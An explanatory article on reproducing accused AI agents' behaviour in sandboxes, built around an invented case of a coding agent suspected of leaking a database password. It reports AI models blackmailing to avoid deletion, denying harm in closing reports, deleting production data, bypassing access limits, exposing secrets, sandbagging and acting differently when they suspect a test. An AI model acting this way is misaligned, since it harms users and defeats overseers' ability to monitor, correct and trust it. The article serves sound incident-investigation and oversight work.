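# Replaying an accused AI agent in a sandbox: fidelity, evaluation awareness and what a failed reproduction shows

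## What it means to replay an accused agent

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell, a browser or a database, over many steps. The model picks a tool, software carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model picks again. Replaying an agent means running it again in a reconstruction of a situation it has already been in. Developers do this to find bugs and train better models. Investigators do it when someone has accused an agent of dangerous behaviour and they want to see the behaviour for themselves.

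The accuser may be a watchdog, an AI system that reviews an agent's actions and reports those it judges dangerous. According to the Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to monitor the traffic of their internal coding agents.

What a watchdog reads is the agent's trajectory, the recorded sequence of its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. *Wink* (2026), which describes a system for steering misbehaving coding agents back on course, treats each new step as a random draw:

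next reasoning and tool call ~ *f*( · | trajectory so far, user's messages, *m*)

Here *m* stands for the surrounding settings, such as the system prompt and tool descriptions. Changing anything to the right of the bar may change the probability of each possible next step. The model may also choose differently the second time even if investigators change nothing.

The software around the model matters too. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, use "scaffolding" to mean the code that assembles the prompts and passes tool calls back and forth. They give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because the scaffolding leaves out some of the terminal's error messages. An investigator who reruns the same model in different scaffolding is therefore testing a somewhat different agent.

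Replays usually take place in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which the agent's commands cannot reach real systems. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 publicly reported agent incidents this way, using synthetic data and no real accounts, services or wallets. For destructive incidents, they gave the agent a real shell inside a container, because an imitation shell would hide how deletion commands resolve file paths.

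### Why people ask for a demonstration

The demand that an accuser supply a working demonstration comes from software security. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* page tells anyone who reports a vulnerability to include a reproducer, which is a way to trigger the fault and confirm that it happened. The page explains that "if an issue cannot be reproduced, it is not exploitable", and so it is not a security bug. In May 2026, Tarreau (2026), in *[PATCH v2 3/3] Documentation* proposed a stricter passage for AI-assisted reports, which were overloading the maintainers. The passage, now part of the kernel documentation, says that a report's validity "should be seriously questioned" if the AI tool cannot produce a working reproducer.

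A company with a watchdog has much the same problem, because accusations take little effort to generate and a lot to check, and some are wrong. Even published reports about agents need correcting. Wang and colleagues compared 253 of them with the most detailed sources available and had to amend 76, usually by changing a number, a date or a model name. Two more directly contradicted their sources. A demonstration that anyone can run protects an agent's developer, and the people who depend on the agent, against an accuser who has misread a log.

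The kernel's rule applies only partly to agents, however. A software flaw behaves more or less the same way given the same input and conditions, and the kernel page asks reporters to list the settings, permissions and timing on which the flaw depends. Even so, reproduction often fails. CVE-Genie, an automated system, reproduced 428 of 841 catalogued software vulnerabilities, but its failure to reproduce the other 413 does not show that they don't exist. Reproducing an agent's harmful act is harder still because the act depends on a model's decision, which can vary from run to run even when nothing else changes.

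### An invented case

The following case is invented. A payments company runs a coding agent on its servers. At 01:30 the payment service goes down, and the engineer on call tells the agent to restore it as fast as possible. The agent reads logs, restarts processes and edits configuration files. At 02:00, on its fortieth step, it runs a command. The watchdog raises an alarm, reporting that the command copied a production credential (the password of the live customer database) to a host outside the company, and the engineer switches the agent off.

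The company will change the password whatever it later learns, because doing so is easy. It also has to decide whether to withdraw the same agent from several hundred other servers or repair a watchdog that raised a false alarm. There may be an innocent explanation. The outside host might belong to a contractor who handles the company's backups, the file might have held a placeholder, or the transfer might have failed. So the company copies what it has saved of the machine into a sandbox and prepares a replay, for which it can choose among three quite different procedures.

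### Playback, prefix replay and rerun

In playback, investigators step through the recorded trajectory or rerun the recorded commands on a copy of the machine, without calling the model. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, built a tool for the first method. It records an agent's every model call, tool call and routing decision, and can later return the recorded outputs in order. Six recorded incidents replayed identically in all 20 repetitions. This result validates little beyond the mechanism, since the incidents had three steps each and a fixed stand-in replaced the model.

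In the payments company's case, investigators can use playback to run the fortieth command in the sandbox, with a harmless receiver in place of the outside host, and watch whether the password leaves the machine. If the command sends an empty file, that seriously weakens the accusation without requiring any theory about the agent. But playback cannot test the agent's decision to run the command because, as Wang and colleagues put it, "rerunning the recorded commands tests only the commands".

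Prefix replay tests the decision. The investigators keep the first 39 steps as they were and let the model generate the fortieth, and everything after it, afresh. *ControlScope* (2026), a study of how agents revise their workflows, defines the procedure as reconstructing all interactions before a chosen point in an isolated workspace. It checks the reconstruction by comparing tool names, arguments, results and final files with the record. The machine has to be in the right state as well as the conversation. *MiRL* (2026), a training method for agents that work in a terminal, gets there by running the recorded commands one by one in a fresh container, and it discards the whole attempt if any command returns a different output. (A saved snapshot of the machine is the other way to do it.)

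A single new sample from the model shows little, so investigators take several. Wang and colleagues took 208 sessions in which a model had caused harm in their sandbox, cut each at the first harmful step, and had the same model choose that step again five times. They classed only 14 of the 208 as rare slips, which the model mostly did not repeat. This is encouraging for prefix replay, but the original sessions had also taken place in the sandbox, so the model met exactly the same context as before. A company that reconstructs a night on its live servers does not have that advantage. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), on debugging multi-agent systems, notes that the record is reliable only for the part before the cut, and only if the relevant outside state has been reset, isolated or restored. From the fortieth step on, something in the sandbox must supply the responses of the payment service and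 the outside host.

With those conditions met, the company can use prefix replay to estimate how often this model, given everything it had seen by 02:00, sends the password out. Investigators can also experiment by deleting the engineer's plea for speed from the context and sampling again, or by substituting a different action and watching what follows. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing agent failures, uses the second method. It resets the environment to the moment before a chosen step, executes another action there, lets the agent continue alone, and counts how many repetitions succeed.

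The last procedure is a rerun from the original task. The agent gets the engineer's instruction and the broken payment service, and starts from step one. A rerun measures how often a job of this kind, in an environment of this kind, ends with a credential leaving the company. It needs no trajectory, so it suits incidents known only from the press. Wang and colleagues used it for their main results, running each of five models three times in every condition. The models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, against at most 1% in matched controls that lacked the hazard the report blamed. In one of the incidents, a coding agent from Replit, a maker of programming tools, deleted a company's production database. In the rebuilt version, the agent wiped the production records in about half of the sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions.

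A rerun agent may never return to the moment in question. *MiRL* explains that it starts from prefixes because long sessions vary so much that waiting for a particular misbehaviour to recur would take a great deal of computing. If, for illustration, the model had a 95% chance of repeating its original choice at each of the 39 earlier steps, its chance of reaching step forty by the same path would be 0.95 to the power of 39, or about 14%. Other paths may lead to the same situation, so this figure does not estimate how often the leak would recur. But if the agent finds the broken setting at step twelve and finishes its job without handling the password, the company learns almost nothing about its behaviour at step forty.

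### What happened and what tends to happen

The watchdog's alarm combines two accusations. The event claim is that the agent sent the credential to the outside host at 02:00 that night. The disposition claim is that the agent tends to leak credentials under certain conditions, for example when a service is down and a person is pressing it to hurry. Either can be true without the other. The agent may have sent the credential that night even if it would do so only once in a thousand runs, or it may be prone to leaking credentials but innocent of this leak because a person did it.

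Something close to the second possibility has happened. One of the reports that Wang and colleagues checked was a headline that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. No number of replays could have established that. If someone had built a sandbox full of video files and watched an agent delete them, the demonstration would have seemed to confirm a false story.

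Evidence for the event claim comes from that night's network log and shell history, the outside host's own files if its owner will share them, and playback of the commands. This evidence is only as reliable as the records behind it. *NovaFabric* (2026), the documentation of a recorder for agent runs, states that "A log anyone can edit is not evidence." The agent's own account is a poor substitute for these records. Wang and colleagues found that in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model's closing message omitted or denied the harm.

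Fresh sampling, by prefix replay or rerun, bears mainly on the disposition claim. Wang and colleagues made a claim about tendencies when they concluded from their successful reproductions that such an incident can happen today, even if the original agent ran on another model. Evidence about what an agent did can also bear on what it tends to do, and vice versa. One confirmed leak proves that the agent is capable of leaking, and if the log is ambiguous, a model that picks the suspect command in nine prefix replays out of ten makes the more incriminating reading more likely. But if the network log plainly records the transfer, even a hundred replays without a leak do not show that it didn't happen. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on the reporting of security incidents with agents, observes that the purpose of such reports remains undefined, and treats reproducing an incident and forensic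 work on it as separate goals. Investigators who don't state which goal they are pursuing can easily answer the wrong question.

Neither claim establishes why the agent acted. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* distinguishes misalignment, where the system knowingly acted against the user's intent, from a mistake, where it caused harm without realising. The post lists ten cases of alarming behaviour that closer study found to have benign explanations. In one, a model that seemed to be underperforming on purpose had often read the documentation it was given as an instruction to underperform. An agent that mistook the outside host for the company's own backup server may well send the password there every time, and the right response would be to correct its information and narrow its permissions.

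### How a replay can miss real misconduct

Suppose the agent did leak the password and would do so again. A replay can still fail to reproduce the leak, for either of two reasons.

One is that the replay lacks the trigger, the condition without which the agent would not have acted as accused. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that usually gives sound advice from a customer's order history, but falls back on generic advice when a limit on requests blocks its access to that history. Anyone who tests it when requests are below the limit will find nothing wrong. A trigger can be as small as a single instruction. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites an experiment by Hopman and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. Removing an instruction to consider what its situation implied for its goals cut the blackmail rate from 86%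 to 18%. Pressure can also be a trigger. Wang and colleagues took the rebuilt incidents that each model had repeated most often and removed the pressure from the task. The share of sessions in which GPT-5.6-sol caused harm fell from at least 85% to 16%. In the payments case, the outage is an obvious possible trigger. If the investigators rebuild the server the next afternoon with the payment service running normally, the agent has no emergency to solve and so no reason to touch the password.

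The other reason is that the agent suspects a test and holds back. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably being tested; *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) traces the term to work by Needham and colleagues in 2025. It threatens any method that infers how a system behaves in deployment from how it behaves in tests, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls it "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may also behave badly because it has noticed that actions in a simulation have no consequences. An agent that would never send a real password to a stranger might send one it believes is fake, and the company would then withdraw it from several hundred servers for something it does only in sandboxes.

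A guilty agent can repair the payment service and leave the password where it was, either because the replay lacks the original trigger or because the agent suspects a test. An innocent agent does the same, so how strongly a clean replay suggests innocence depends on how often the procedure reproduces misconduct in cases already known to be genuine.

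## Restoring the agent and its machine from a snapshot

To sample the fortieth step again, the payments company has to restore the agent and its server to their state just before 02:00. This requires a snapshot, a saved copy of the state of the agent and its machine at one moment. The outside state is everything beyond that copy that the agent could read or change, including live services and the clock, and it needs separate treatment.

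### What to save

| What to save | What it covers in the payments case |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | The particular release that answered that night, not only its product name |
| System prompt and tool definitions | The standing instructions, and the description of each tool the agent could call |
| Context | Everything the model could read before step 40, including any summary that had replaced older text |
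| Memory | Notes that the agent kept from earlier sessions |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, random seed and other settings that affect how the model picks its words |
| Random-number state | How far each program had read into its sequence of random numbers |
| Files | Code, configuration, logs and the stored password |
| Running processes | The half-restarted payment service, its open connections and the contents of its memory |
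| Databases | Their contents, and any changes still in progress |

The model version is easy to get wrong because a provider can change a model without changing its name. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI update in April 2025 that made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering. The experiments in *Repair or Resample?* have the same problem, because they used a hosted model under the name deepseek-v4-flash and their records do not confirm which provider or server revision handled the requests.

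The saved parts must also be consistent with each other. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, distinguish the history the model reads from the state of the environment and of running processes. If investigators delete an early mistake from the history but leave the file it damaged, the agent faces a situation that could not have arisen, and its reaction is hard to interpret.

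Nobody can save most of this after the event. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the companies that deploy agents keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and share them with investigators on request. Current practice seems to fall well short. In *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, Solozobov (2026) scored existing agent traces on whether they held enough evidence to reconstruct a decision. Four inputs that looked alike scored between 0.458 and 0.833 out of 1, and none of the scored traces met the conditions for a replay with altered permissions, policy or monitoring. The sample is small, but a company that designed its logs for billing or debugging should expect gaps.

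### Images and re-execution

The company can restore the server from an image, which is a copy of the machine's disk and sometimes its memory. Or it can start from a clean machine and rerun the agent's recorded commands.

An image preserves the results of commands that nobody could repeat, such as a download from a page that has since changed. But it contains only what the copying software was built to copy, so an image of the disk alone loses the running processes and the contents of their memory. Restoring files can also fail without warning. Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps such as Gmail and Venmo. The program raised no error but kept using the database it already had in memory instead. The researchers noticed only because they compared the contents.

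If the company made its image after the engineer switched the agent off, the image includes the effects of the fortieth command and anything the agent did next. Investigators need an image from shortly before 02:00, or an earlier one they can work forward from.

Re-executing the agent's commands rebuilds processes as well as files, because the programs go through the same operations again. It misses changes that the commands did not cause, such as a setting the engineer edited by hand at 01:45. It also repeats the commands' effects, so the sandbox has to be sealed first. The same commands can also produce a different result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point to a study by Min and colleagues that rebuilt 590 situations in AppWorld by re-execution. The study checked a hash (a short fingerprint computed from data) of the instructions for rebuilding each state, but not of the rebuilt state.

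Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, combined the two methods to restart coding agents from the middle of failed attempts to fix software bugs. They re-executed each attempt in a fresh container. After every command, they masked values that differ harmlessly, such as timestamps and memory addresses, and compared the printed output, return code and changed files with the record. They saved an image every five steps up to step 50 and every ten steps after that. To restart an agent from step 37, they could load the image from step 35 and run two more commands. This seems the best arrangement for an investigation too, provided that someone recorded enough to check each step.

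### Serving results from the record

The agent's own software also has a state, such as which of several cooperating models acts next or how many times a tool call has failed. SymTrace, the recorder described in *Repair or Resample?*, rebuilds that state without copying it. In snapshot mode it saves the task, the initial state, the settings, and every request to a model or tool and its result. It also saves the order of these events and the dependencies between them.

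To replay a run, SymTrace restarts the agent's software from the beginning. Each time the software calls a model or a tool, SymTrace compares the request with the recorded one. It returns the recorded result if they match and stops if they differ. When the software reaches the chosen step, SymTrace lets the model and tools respond live.

For this to work, the software must behave the same way whenever it receives the same results, and the recorder must have captured every result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects its state. Even then, replaying a recorded result restores only what the agent saw, not the tool's effects on the machine. Suppose that at step 30 the agent edited a configuration file and the tool reported success. SymTrace can return that report without making the edit. If the model then goes live at step 40 and opens the file, it finds the old settings and may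 reasonably conclude that something strange is going on. Investigators therefore have to restore the file separately.

Chronicle, the tool by Chawla and Koul whose six recorded failures replayed identically 20 times, gives its user more choice about what runs live. In what they call cut-point replay, the user picks any set of model calls, tool calls and routing decisions to run live, and Chronicle returns the recorded results for the rest. It numbers each use of a component, so the third call to a model receives the third recorded answer.

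In one of the six failures, a customer asked a trading agent for a trade worth about $1,000, but the order tool read the dollar amount as a number of shares and sold 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. To test a repaired tool, Chronicle replays the model's first decision from the record, then runs the tool and the model's final step live. The test fails with the old tool, which makes the sale, and passes with the repaired one, which blocks it. Chawla and Koul got the right result for all six failures. The other five were an oversized refund, an invoice in the wrong currency, an email to too many people, a payment to a substituted account and the deletion of a production file. A comparison method that replayed every step from the record could not distinguish the old tools from the repaired ones because it never ran the tools.

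Chawla and Koul then made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools. The tests detected 51, and none of the other 141 would have allowed the recorded harmful action. But they wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together, so the result may not apply to incidents they did not design.

The payments company could use the same procedure to find out whether a rule against transfers to unlisted hosts would have stopped the fortieth command. It could also use Chronicle for a prefix replay from step 40, but the tool has limitations that would matter there. Chronicle raises an error if a component runs more or fewer times than before, but it does not detect every change of order, and it cannot control a source of variation that nobody marked for recording. It also removes secrets before it stores anything, so a model that continued from the record would read a placeholder where the original agent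 had read a password.

### Why the same input can lead to a different action

Even after a perfect restoration, the model's output is still partly random. The model samples one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the temperature setting controls how strongly the sampling favours the most likely tokens. If the model had a 30% chance that night of issuing the command that sent the password, most faithful replays will produce a different command.

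A hosted model, which runs on a provider's servers, often varies in its output even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives two causes that act together. First, computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the sum. In arithmetic with three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000 because each 4 is lost in rounding, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Second, providers process many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can reverse the ranking of two almost equally likely tokens, and everything the model writes afterwards then follows from a different token. The agent's actions at 02:00 may therefore have depended partly on how many other customers were using the model.

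Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent three requests to a hosted model again, with every byte and the random seed unchanged. None of the four resulting pairs of responses matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. Four pairs are very few, and the provider may have ignored the seed.

Because of this, Shah does not assume that a replay will reproduce the original decisions. Shah's software, also called Causal Agent Replay, reports an action-match rate, which is how often the model picks the recorded action when given the recorded situation again. Shah observes that a local model with a fixed seed, handling one request at a time, replays exactly. The paper describes the measurement for hosted models but, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out, gives no figure.

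A low match rate may mean that the investigators restored the wrong state or that the original action was an unlikely draw. Measuring the rate at undisputed steps helps to narrow down the cause. If the model usually repeats each of its first 39 actions when started from the history recorded up to that point, but never repeats the fortieth, the restoration is probably sound in general, and the investigators can concentrate on what was special about the fortieth step.

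*Repair or Resample?* gives the best measure here of how much runs still vary after an exact restoration. The researchers took 536 failed runs by teams of web agents, restored the steps before each failure without error, and let the agents continue with the temperature at zero. The same failure recurred in 80.78% of attempts, compared with 67.97% when the agents started the task from the beginning. The difference was about 10 percentage points when the replay reused only two or three recorded events, as most did, and about 26 points when it reused nine or more. In one case, three replays with identical beginnings ended in three different unsupported answers. In another, Wikipedia's server answered the original request but rejected the replayed one because it had received too many requests.

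These agents were failing at tasks, not misbehaving, and an AI judge decided whether two failures were the same. An audit of 72 judgments confirmed five errors, all of them real recurrences that the judge had missed, so the true recurrence rate is probably a little higher. But because the procedure fails to reproduce close to one known failure in five, a single failed attempt should not clear an accused agent.

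### How to check a restored machine

Investigators should check whether the restored machine matches the original before they run the agent on it, and the answer depends heavily on what they compare. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, took all 71 failed runs from an archive of a GPT-4o agent's work in AppWorld and re-executed the agent's recorded code without calling the model. They replayed each run twice using the settings declared in the archive, and twice more using the same settings but resetting the random-number generator before every interaction, for a total of 284 replays.

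They compared the printed text, the changes to the databases, and the verdict of AppWorld's automatic checker, including how many of its tests passed.

| What had to match the record | Runs that matched, declared settings (of 71) | Runs that matched, random numbers reset (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| Text, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

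Under the declared settings, 29 runs failed the strictest comparison. In 25 of them, the first mismatch was in text about when a login token expires. Liu and Lu executed the rest of the code anyway, and 24 of the 25 ended with the recorded database changes and verdict, while one ran out of time. So a text mismatch usually did not mean that the machine had ended in the wrong state. In the other four runs, the text and verdicts matched but the databases did not. The differences included stored password-reset codes, which would matter to a company investigating a leaked password.

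Investigators still can't ignore the text, because Liu and Lu were replaying fixed code, whereas a live agent reads the text and may react to a changed expiry time. Even the strictest comparison can miss a difference that matters. In one case the two kinds of replay passed all three tests and their database contents agreed, but the original login token had a different status in each. The researchers added a short program that logged out and then tried to use that token. On one restored machine the token still worked and the program added a playlist entry, but on the other, logging out had cancelled the token and the request was refused. This was a single case with an invented continuation, so it shows only that such differences can occur. Still, an agent accused of misusing a credential might succeed on one of these machines and give up on the other.

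The checker can also spoil the comparison. In ten runs, running it first changed which database the export function saved, which made a correct replay look wrong. Saving the databases before running any checker avoids this.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that copies restored from the same snapshot can match each other and still differ from the original run, an error that comparing the copies would never reveal. They used an environment whose tools fail at random, with a fixed script in place of the model so that any variation had to come from the machine. They saved 24 states, restored each one five times, and confirmed by their hashes that the copies were identical. The copies also behaved identically when the script continued from them, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

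The cause was the random-number generator. A generator started from a given seed always produces the same sequence, and the original run was partway through it. Each restored copy began again at the start, so its tools failed at different moments. When the researchers also saved and restored the position in the sequence, all 24 cases agreed with the original run at both failure rates. Rebuilding the state by re-executing the recorded steps worked equally well, because this advanced the generator to the same position.

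For this reason they propose that anyone who draws conclusions from replays should publish a replay certificate, which reports a measured rate of agreement between the restored state and a separate reference run, not just between restored copies. Where exact repetition is impossible, as it may be with a hosted model, the certificate would instead show that the distributions of behaviour in restored and original runs differ by no more than a margin chosen in advance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no such measurement in the agent-replay methods they reviewed, including Causal Agent Replay.

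It is still unclear how much this matters for accused agents. The script retried each tool until it succeeded, so the final grade was the same in every case. The study did not test whether a model would behave differently, but it might well, since a tool that fails at a bad moment can push an agent towards a workaround.

The payments company can test its method on the steps that nobody disputes, since it cannot rerun that night for a reference. If it has an image from step 20, it can restore that, run the recorded commands for steps 21 to 39, and compare the results with the record. A close match would give it some reason to trust the same method at step 40.

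### Which step to restore

The watchdog singled out step 40 because that is when the password supposedly left the machine, but the agent may have decided at an earlier step to send it. Shah describes a support agent that reads a customer's message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund, looks up the order, decides to refund it, and then calls the refund tool. An investigator who resamples only the tool call will almost always see the refund again, because the decision is already in the text that the model reads.

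Causal Agent Replay looks for the decision that led to a bad outcome by resampling each step in turn, letting the agent continue, and measuring how often the outcome recurs. Resampling an early step also resamples every later one, so early steps can appear important when they are not. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which resampling still makes a statistically clear difference. A second method divides responsibility between steps that cause harm only in combination. Shah has validated both methods only on small artificial models with known answers, and the software does not cover real tools with side effects.

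Shen and colleagues did something similar with working coding agents. They define the value of a prefix as

*V*(*h*) = the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from history *h* with its remaining steps

and estimate it by restarting the agent repeatedly from the same point. They used eight restarts at each saved image and up to 32 around the largest fall in *V*, for an average of 331 restarts per failed run. Across 47 failed runs, the largest fall typically came a little over a quarter of the way through. In 35 of them it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code, usually while the agent was only reading. Even this effort locates the step imprecisely, and in simulations the full procedure named exactly the right one only 28% of the time.

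AI judges that read the transcripts did much worse. Four OpenAI models, asked for the first mistake in each failed run, named the decisive step in 7 of 188 answers. The two newest also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. The judges were looking for ordinary errors, not misconduct, so these figures don't measure a watchdog's false-alarm rate, but they suggest that investigators shouldn't rely on a watchdog to choose the step to restore from. The payments company would do better to restore the agent at several points, including one before it first opened the file with the password. If the leak recurs from step 39 but hardly ever from step 20, something between those steps made it likely.

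### Runs that fail to restore

Some runs cannot be restored accurately, and the usual response is to drop them. Shen and colleagues discarded any run whose replay differed from the record and tried to replace it with another of similar length that had ended the same way. They restored 70 of the 94 runs they tried. The rate was 71% for short runs, 60% for medium ones and 90% for long ones that had reached the step limit. In 22 of the 24 rejected runs, the printed output differed because commands had produced values, such as random tokens, that the masking rules did not cover.

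Rejecting runs that failed to restore was reasonable for the study's purpose, because an agent restarted from the wrong state is continuing a different run. But the replacements also had to restore successfully, so the final sample resembled the original in length and ending but contained fewer runs that printed random values. If agents behave differently in such runs, the results will not apply to them. The study can't show whether agents do, because it never continued the runs it rejected.

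In an investigation, the missing runs could easily be the important ones. Under the declared settings, Liu and Lu's strictest comparison accepted all 41 runs with at most one login request, but only 1 of the 30 with two or more. It accepted none of the 20 runs that used several apps. With the random numbers reset, it accepted 27 of the 30 and 18 of the 20. Liu and Lu did not measure whether losing these runs would change anyone's conclusions about agents, but it clearly could. Suppose the payments company collects past incidents it knows are genuine, to learn how often its replays reproduce real misconduct. If it drops every incident that fails a strict text comparison, it may have hardly any left that involve credentials, and the rate it calculates will be a poor guide to the present case.

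It is better to repair the cause of the mismatch, for example by saving the state of the random-number generator, than to drop the runs or loosen the test until they pass. If no repair is possible, the company should report how many runs it lost and of what kind. Similarly, if investigators cannot restore the accused agent's server well enough to run a replay, they should record the accusation as untested, not as a failed reproduction.

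## Standing in for the network, credentials, clock and other outside state

Once the payments company has restored its server to the moment before step 40, the model can choose any command, including many that reach beyond the server. It can contact the outside host, log in to the live customer database, or check with the bank's systems whether payments are going through. The replay may repeat the leak if the real systems respond, but replacing them with stand-ins means the agent is not in quite the same situation as on the night of the incident.

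In June 2026, OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) described forecasting a new model's behaviour with prefix replays, in which the unreleased model writes the next response in a real conversation with a released model. The paper points out that an agent's session can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change outside state, and that rebuilding that state exactly may be infeasible. But letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms the researchers want to forecast. Investigators have even more reason to keep an agent away from live systems if someone has already accused it of doing damage there.

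### Network access

On the night of the alarm, the agent could open connections to addresses outside the company. In a sandbox, it can usually open none, or only a few that the investigators have approved.

*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026), a Cornell University study of how agents react to ordinary errors, used containers that could still reach most of the internet. In a trial run, an agent requested a text file on a researcher's website and received a simulated "404" (page not found) error. It tried variants of the address, found the researcher's account on the code-sharing site GitHub, and read every text file there. One of them was a well-known AI safety benchmark that included requests for instructions on making a bioweapon. As a result, OpenAI flagged and blocked the team's account, and the university administration and campus security eventually became involved.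 The team now distributes its software with outbound connections switched off.

Sealing the network can easily remove the trigger in the payments case. Suppose the agent checked whether the outside host was reachable and sent the password only after the host replied. In a sealed sandbox, the check fails and the agent never sends the password. The company can avoid this by placing a harmless receiver at the host's address, as it did for playback, and making it reply as the real host did.

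The sandbox also has to reproduce the connections that failed. If the agent used the outside host because the company's own backup server was down, a sandbox with a working backup server removes the reason for the leak.

### Credentials

The company has changed the password since the alarm, so the original no longer works. Putting the new one in the sandbox would be reckless, because any real credential the agent can reach may end up in its output, and then in the logs that investigators share. In one of Jha and colleagues' runs, an agent that lacked permission to read a file found it could use administrator rights. It printed all its environment settings, which included the secret it wanted and the researchers' own OpenAI key.

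The company will therefore use an invented password. But suppose the original agent tested the real password on the live database at step 38 and got in. If the invented password fails the same test, the agent has no reason to send it anywhere, and the replay appears to show no misconduct. The agent may also start searching for a password that works, which would look like misconduct even though the sandbox caused it. A local copy of the database that accepts the invented password avoids both problems. The agent's own account must also have the same permissions as in the original run. Otherwise, an agent that could read the password file then might be unable to read it in the replay.

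### The clock

A replay takes place days or weeks after the event. If the sandbox shows the current time, login tokens will have expired and the outage in the logs will look days or weeks old. If investigators set the clock back to the time of the event, any live service the agent can still read will use the current time. Investigators also have to disable scheduled jobs that might send real invoices or emails, which adds another difference from the original environment.

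Time could be the trigger in the payments case. Suppose a contractor's backup was due at 02:15 and the agent sent the password so that the backup could run. If the sandbox clock is set to the following afternoon, or the company has deleted the backup from the sandbox's schedule, the agent has no reason to send the password, and the company loses the evidence for an innocent explanation.

AppWorld's stopped clock partly explains why the login token in Liu and Lu's test survived logging out on only one of the two restored machines. AppWorld gives each token a randomly chosen expiry time, so two logins at the same moment produce the same token if the random choice is also the same. On one machine, 20 logins produced 20 different tokens. On the other, the researchers had reset the random number generator before every step, so all the logins produced the same token, and logging out cancelled it.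 AppWorld kept the list of cancelled tokens outside its databases, so comparing the databases did not reveal the difference.

### Other services and the faults they produced

The agent's situation also included the bank's systems, the sites it downloaded software from, and perhaps other agents working on the same outage. These keep changing after the incident. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 121 live servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. In 88% of the tests the agent had to read live data, and in the other 12% it had to change something. The researchers sandboxed every server that an agent could change, and they scored models on recorded responses because scores on live servers would have depended on the day of the test.

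The most important difference in the payments case may be that the services now work. Jha and colleagues gave agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file or analysing data at a web address, and simulated a single fault in each of 2,000 runs, such as a missing file, a refusal of permission, or a "429" error, which means that the sender has made too many requests. Nobody tried to mislead the agents. In 1,297 of these runs (64.9%), the agent did at least one thing that the researchers classed as unsafe and of medium or high severity. This behaviour included searching private files, getting round access limits and emailing strangers for help, though the email tool was fake. In 406 successful runs without a fault, the same grading found one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity.

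A language model graded the runs. A second model, from another company, agreed with it on whether a run contained such behaviour in 82% of a sample of cases. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but the contrast is far too large for grading errors to explain. The comparison slightly favours the runs without faults, because the researchers graded only those that succeeded.

The kind of fault also mattered. With GPT-5 as the model, the researchers' counts add up to 141 behaviours of medium or high severity in the 72 runs with a 429 error, but only 4 in 72 runs where a page loaded without some of the requested details. Replacing one fault with another can therefore remove the trigger almost as completely as repairing the service.

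If the payments agent took the password only after the proper login service had refused it access several times, investigators need to reproduce those refusals, with the same wording if possible. A replay in which the login service works tests how the agent behaves under normal conditions. Investigators should also avoid adding faults, because a sandbox without a network produces its own errors, which may lead an innocent agent to do something similar to what it is accused of.

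### Recorded responses

Investigators have four main ways to stand in for outside state, and each suits different parts of the payments case.

| Substitute | What it could supply in the payments case | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded responses | The outside host's original reply, if the agent sends the same command | No reply to a command that the agent did not use before |
| Time-matched copy of the code | The company's own payment service, running on that night's code | Nothing from the bank or the outside host |
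| Read-only connections | The bank's status page | The page now reports that all is well |
| Tool simulator | A plausible reply to any command | The reply may not fit the true state of the machine |

Recorded responses are easy to supply and exact as long as the agent repeats its earlier requests. In Kamiński and colleagues' tests, an agent may take recorded steps in a different order, and its requests need only be close to the recorded ones. But a request with no recorded counterpart returns an error, and an agent that finds a wholly new route to the goal fails the test. The researchers accept this limitation to give every model the same conditions.

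Replaying only recorded replies can bias the test against an accused agent. The recording contains a reply from the outside host because the original agent contacted it, but none from the engineer if the original agent never asked for help. Repeating the leak therefore works in the replay, while trying to ask the engineer produces an error. Errors of this kind often lead to unsafe behaviour, so they may push an innocent agent towards the act under investigation, which makes a repeated leak much weaker evidence than it looks.

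A replayed request can also fail to match a recorded response because of a small difference, such as a slightly different search radius or an extra decimal place in a coordinate. This happens in *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of travel-planning agents, despite its large store of recorded responses. When no record matches, a language model invents a response, using the eight most similar recorded ones as examples. The benchmark logs each invented response separately and never adds it to the store of real ones. Investigators should keep the same separation so they can check whether the accused behaviour recurred after a real response or an invented one.

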